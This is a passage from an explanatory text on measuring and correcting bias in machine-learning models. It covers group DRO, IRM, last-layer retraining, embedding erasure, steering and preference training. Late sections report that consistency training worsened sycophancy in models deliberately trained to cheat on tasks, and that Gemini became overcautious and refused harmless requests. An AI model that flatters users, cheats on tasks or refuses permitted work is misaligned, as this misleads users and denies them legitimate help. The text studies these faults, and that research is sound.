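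The data must be "sufficiently representative" and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. Providers also have to state what they assume the data measure. For a system like the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, that would include the assumption that a patient's costs indicate how ill the patient is.

Article 10 sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use. Representative data aren't enough, because the 1,000 bird photos represent their original context perfectly and a network trained on them still learns the background rule. The duty to examine the data for bias is therefore more useful than the requirement that they be representative.

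These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under that law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as many medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

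One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the quality management standard as finished and the rest as still in development.

To balance groups, developers also need to know who belongs to each, which can mean handling sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The amending law moved the rules on this into a new article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough and the use is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The new article also lets organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, use such data on these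 terms, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

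## Correcting the training and the trained model

Developers who know which group each example belongs to can change the loss that training minimizes instead of changing the data. If the model is already trained, they can retrain part of it, edit its embeddings or give it instructions.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

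$$\min_w \max_g E_g(w)$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights and $E_g$ is its average loss in group $g$. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the background rule's largest group loss on the 1,000 bird photos is 1 and the shape rule's is 0.10, so group DRO selects the shape rule.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a rough version of the algorithm, which finds the group with the largest loss, takes a training step on that group alone and repeats. Sagawa and colleagues made this more stable by giving each group an importance $q_g$, with all the importances adding up to 1. After measuring the losses, the training program updates

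$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q E_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q E_h}}$$

and then takes an ordinary training step on $\sum_g q_g E_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal importance and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta_q = 0.1$ and unchanged losses, their importances are 27% and 73% after ten updates. As the network improves on the second group, that group's loss falls and the importances stop moving apart.

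Group DRO fails if the network can memorize its training data, because every group's loss then falls to almost zero and there is no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits, group DRO and plain training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization by stopping training early or by heavily penalizing large weights. On Waterbirds, the penalty lowered plain training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit all the data fits the rare groups poorly. With group DRO, the same penalty gave 84.6%.

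After further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for reweighting and 63.7% for plain training. Its average accuracy was 93.5%, down from 97.0% with plain training. Its advantage over reweighting was larger on MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, where fixed weights overemphasized a rare group. Worst-group accuracy there was 77.7% for group DRO and 64.8% for reweighting, which did slightly worse than plain training.

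### Misleading losses and missing groups

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse performance. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail in speech recognition, where a common loss tends to grow with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings in the paper's data, so group DRO weighted it heavily even though the system transcribed it comparatively well. Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 settings, each with six languages, and in seven of them it also raised the error rate of the worst-performing language.

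Bartelds and colleagues compared batches of similar total length and changed the exponent in the update from $\eta_q E_g$ to

$$\frac{\eta_q E_g}{q_g + \alpha}$$

so that a group's importance grows more slowly once it is large. If the losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, the original update eventually gives the second group all the importance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new one settles at 7% and 93%. It reduced the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings, by up to 47.1%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which large losses from early in training keep influencing the importances, by dividing each group's loss by the current average.

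Group DRO also protects only the groups that developers list. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two effects. Either plain training does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or group DRO can choose a model that does worse on the omitted group. An omitted group won't necessarily suffer, but a good worst-group score doesn't measure how well the model performs on it.

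### Treating mistakes as the rare group

If nobody has labelled the groups, a biased network's mistakes can replace the missing labels. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Evan Liu and colleagues train a network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on data in which those examples count many times. If the first network classified the birds by background alone, it would misclassify exactly the 50 mismatched photos, and counting each of them 19 times would balance the data as well as using group labels.

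The method assumes that the first network relies on the shortcut and that most of its mistakes are exceptions to that shortcut. If the first network trains for too long, it makes no mistakes on the training data, and the second network has none to emphasize. If many labels are wrong, the second network learns from the mislabeled examples. Developers also have to choose when to stop training the first network and how much extra weight to give its mistakes, and the published version used group labels to make these choices.

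Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much this matters by choosing the settings by accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group. Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA, where plain training scored 57.6%. The method did more harm on a registry of heart patients, where it scored 67.2% and plain training scored 93.3%.

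Their own method, MARLA, keeps the trained network and adds a small correction to its output. It gives more weight to examples where the network assigned the right answer a low probability, and limits the correction to the few directions in the embeddings along which those examples vary most. Without group labels, it scored 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 94.2% on the heart patients. It can't help if the network's embeddings don't contain the features needed for the right answer.

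### Invariant risk minimization

Sometimes developers don't know the groups but do know which context each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use differences between contexts to identify spurious features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$, meaning a way of turning the input into features, for which one classifier $c$ is optimal in every training context:

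$$c \in \arg\min_{\bar c}\, R_e(\bar c \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training context } e$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in context $e$.

They tested this with coloured digits like those Lin and colleagues later used. A digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time in every context. Its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training context and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test context.

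The optimal confidence, in log-odds, for a classifier that uses colour is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in the first training context and $\ln 9 = 2.20$ in the second, so no single colour classifier is optimal in both. For shape, it is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ in both. IRM therefore excludes colour. Group DRO would not exclude it if the two contexts were used as groups, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in each and shape only 75%.

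The exact condition is hard to optimize, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_e \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{v}\, R_e(v\,\Phi)\big|_{v=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

In this version $\Phi$ is the whole network and $v$ multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if neither raising nor lowering the network's confidence would reduce the loss in that context.

| Training method | Accuracy, training contexts | Accuracy, test context |
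|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty measures only whether the overall level of confidence is right, so a rule can avoid it without being optimal in every context. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found such failures on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used a different colouring scheme, IRM did no better than plain training, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly.

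Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models also requires the number of contexts to grow with the number of input features. Two contexts were enough for the digits, but the researchers do not prove that a few are enough for neural networks in general.

### How well plain training does when carefully tuned

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, later compared it with other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They tested nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven collections of images, among them the coloured digits and the camera-trap pictures. In each test, they held out one context and trained on the rest. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

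Plain training matched the other methods when all were tested under the same conditions. On a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% in the hidden context, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. The comparison with the published result would be unfair by itself, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work and varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them.

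Choosing the settings is part of the problem. On the coloured digits, IRM was 16.6 points less accurate than plain training in the training contexts. A developer who chose between them using new images from those contexts would reject IRM, and the developer has no images from the test context. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

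Their results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, because their version of group DRO used whole contexts as groups rather than combinations of label and spurious feature. The results show that new methods should be compared with well-tuned baselines. This tuning should include the learning rate, since Barsbey and colleagues found that high learning rates compared well with other settings and standard penalties at reducing reliance on shortcuts.

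### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network on all the data in the ordinary way, freeze every layer except the last, and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The retraining takes little computation because the new layer is only a logistic regression.

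The method raises worst-group accuracy from about 73% to 93% on Waterbirds and from 47% to 88% on CelebA. Since the earlier layers don't change, they must already have extracted enough information about the bird's shape, and plain training had given the background too much weight. This qualifies the account of gradient starvation, because a network can learn a core feature weakly, or have it from earlier training, and still base its predictions on the shortcut. The image networks in these tests had first trained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of kinds of bird, so a network trained only on Waterbirds might have fewer useful features to recover.

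Sometimes the feature doesn't reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

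### Waterbirds scores from 2019 to 2026

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-group accuracy for older and newer methods on four benchmarks. Two of the newer methods, Evidential Alignment (2025) and CHORD, which the paper introduces, use no group labels. Evidential Alignment uses a network's uncertainty to find its biases. CHORD uses several other pre-trained networks to identify candidate examples that may be unusual for their class. It then tests whether suppressing the unusual feature moves an example back towards its correct class, and uses the examples that pass to retrain the last layer.

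| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Group DRO (2019) | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice (2021) | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | Small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Evidential Alignment (2025) | None | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
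| CHORD (2026) | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The best Waterbirds score has risen by less than two points since 2019, and mislabelled birds in the data set may prevent much further improvement. The main advance is that newer methods get similar scores without group labels.

That advance is less secure than the table suggests. When Gourabathina and colleagues reran Evidential Alignment without group labels, it scored 78.9% on Waterbirds and 48.4% on the online comments. CHORD retrains the last layer on each benchmark's validation set, and in the Waterbirds set, half of each kind of bird appear on the wrong background. The method isn't given labels identifying these photos, but it still benefits from data that a developer with only the skewed photos wouldn't have. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced in this way, so CHORD's 89.1% there is more convincing.

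Li and colleagues also tested CHORD on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4% but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%, a much larger drop than on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found that fairness corrections often fail at a second hospital, which is another reason for caution.

### Erasing a direction from an embedding

All these methods need training data, but another approach edits what a trained model has already stored. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then removed it from the embeddings of words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Fein and colleagues used the same subtraction on length in reward models.

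Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that most of the bias remained in the edited embeddings. They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women in the original embeddings, then clustered the edited embeddings of those words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on some of the edited embeddings identified the original association of other words 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to "receptionist" and other words associated with women.

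Later methods remove more. *LEACE* (Nora Belrose and colleagues, 2023) makes the smallest change to the embeddings, measured by average squared distance, after which every group has the same average embedding:

$$E[h \mid \text{group}] = E[h]$$

After erasure, a linear classifier trained in the usual way predicts the attribute no better than one that ignores the embedding. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed, for example if one group's embeddings are more spread out than the other's. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use an attribute that was erased at an earlier layer.

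### Steering and instructions in realistic tasks

Steering changes a model's internal values while it runs. One method, CAA, calculates the average difference between the values that contrasting prompts produce and adds it to the model's values. FairSteer makes a similar change only when a small classifier detects bias. Instructions in the prompt take even less effort. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that suitable instructions greatly reduced discrimination in Claude 2's decisions about short hypothetical cases.

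In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks made the prompts for a CV-screening task longer and more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture and strict selection criteria. Anti-bias instructions that had worked in a simple version then failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Neutralizing the directions for race and gender inside open models reduced the differences to under 2.5% in every case. Erasure can therefore change decisions even though a classifier might still recover the attribute.

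Sakib and colleagues compared instructions and steering on hospital discharge summaries. The table shows how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. They tested CAA and FairSteer on about 70% of the documents.

| Method | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use clinical findings only" | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
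| "Be objective and neutral" | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| CAA | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
| FairSteer | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| Sakib and colleagues' method | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

These rates imply that the model was initially right about 87% of the time, so changing 3% of its right answers to wrong ones can outweigh correcting 13% of its errors. The result for reasoning probably includes formatting failures, because the researchers counted any reply that matched none of the answer options as wrong.

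Sakib and colleagues' method does not intervene on 40% of the documents. If the model's preference grows from layer to layer, the method reinforces it. If an early preference for "yes" stays flat, the method counteracts it. This was the best method in this comparison, but it reduced the overall share of documents whose answer changed with the patient's stated gender only from 25.1% to 21.5%, and the share rose for two of the 16 diseases.

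### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer in different circumstances, for example with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests seven versions of this method on open models deliberately trained to have particular faults. One fault was a shortcut in restaurant reviews, where a mention of "ambiance" was correlated with certain ratings in training but not in testing.

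Consistency training left the shortcut almost unchanged. It usually reduced cheating on tasks, but it made sycophancy worse in most runs. Some versions generate several answers and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani proved that this selection strengthens a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Much of the reduction in other faults came from training on the model's own answers, without any selection. Faults that developers plant in a model may respond differently from ones it picked up by itself.

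### What preference training leaves in place

Preference training can change stereotyped answers, but only where the reward model distinguishes between them. A standard version rewards high scores and penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier self. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

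Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an openly sexist reply scores 5 points less than a polite one. Training then divides the odds of the sexist reply by $e^5$, or about 148. Now suppose the earlier model gives Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop 80% of the time. Neither this assignment nor the reverse looks offensive by itself, so the two may earn equal rewards. In that case, the trained model will still choose the stereotyped one 80% of the time.

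Real networks share weights between prompts, so training on one kind of answer can affect others. Still, the evidence mostly fits the view that bias persists in answers the training didn't target. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models' open statements about Black people more favourable without reducing their prejudice against African American English. GPT-4's stereotyped answers to Bai and colleagues' indirect tests also fit this view. OLMo is a partial exception, because preference training changed how often the model wrote about women, though the training made some imbalances larger.

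### When a correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said the tuning meant to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

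A rule that adds diversity to every picture corrects one bias but ignores context. It improves pictures of "an engineer", where the user hasn't specified anyone and the model would otherwise draw mostly men, but it makes pictures of a particular group of people in history inaccurate. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Yixin Wan and colleagues found that instructions to include diverse people made historical scenes by the image generator DALL-E 3 less accurate. Accuracy improved when a language model was first used to assess who had taken part.

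### When fair treatment requires recognizing differences

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that a model is sometimes right to treat groups differently, though most bias tests count any difference as a fault. For example, US law on compulsory military service applies to men but not women, so a model that describes the same duty for both is wrong. They also argue that calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than calling girls terrorists, because the first draws on an existing stereotype.

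They wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets, some about facts and some about values. Some questions call for different answers for different groups, and others don't. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind in which the model correctly distinguishes the groups. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are appropriate. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a model distinguishes the groups correctly in 60 of the first kind and wrongly in 20 of the second. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 60/80, or 75%. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero, though it would pass a test based on counterfactual pairs.

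Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Some that scored almost perfectly on earlier fairness tests did much worse on these questions, and instructions to avoid bias tended to reduce difference awareness. A developer who used only the earlier tests could therefore reduce a model's difference awareness while its fairness scores improved.

The argument is strongest for questions of fact, because anyone can check who a law applies to. Questions of value are harder because reasonable people disagree about which insults do more harm, and a model trained on one set of answers would adopt the judgements of whoever wrote them. Allowing a model to treat groups differently could also let stereotypes back in. Wang and colleagues' second measure guards against this by penalizing distinctions that the question doesn't justify, but someone still has to decide which distinctions are justified.
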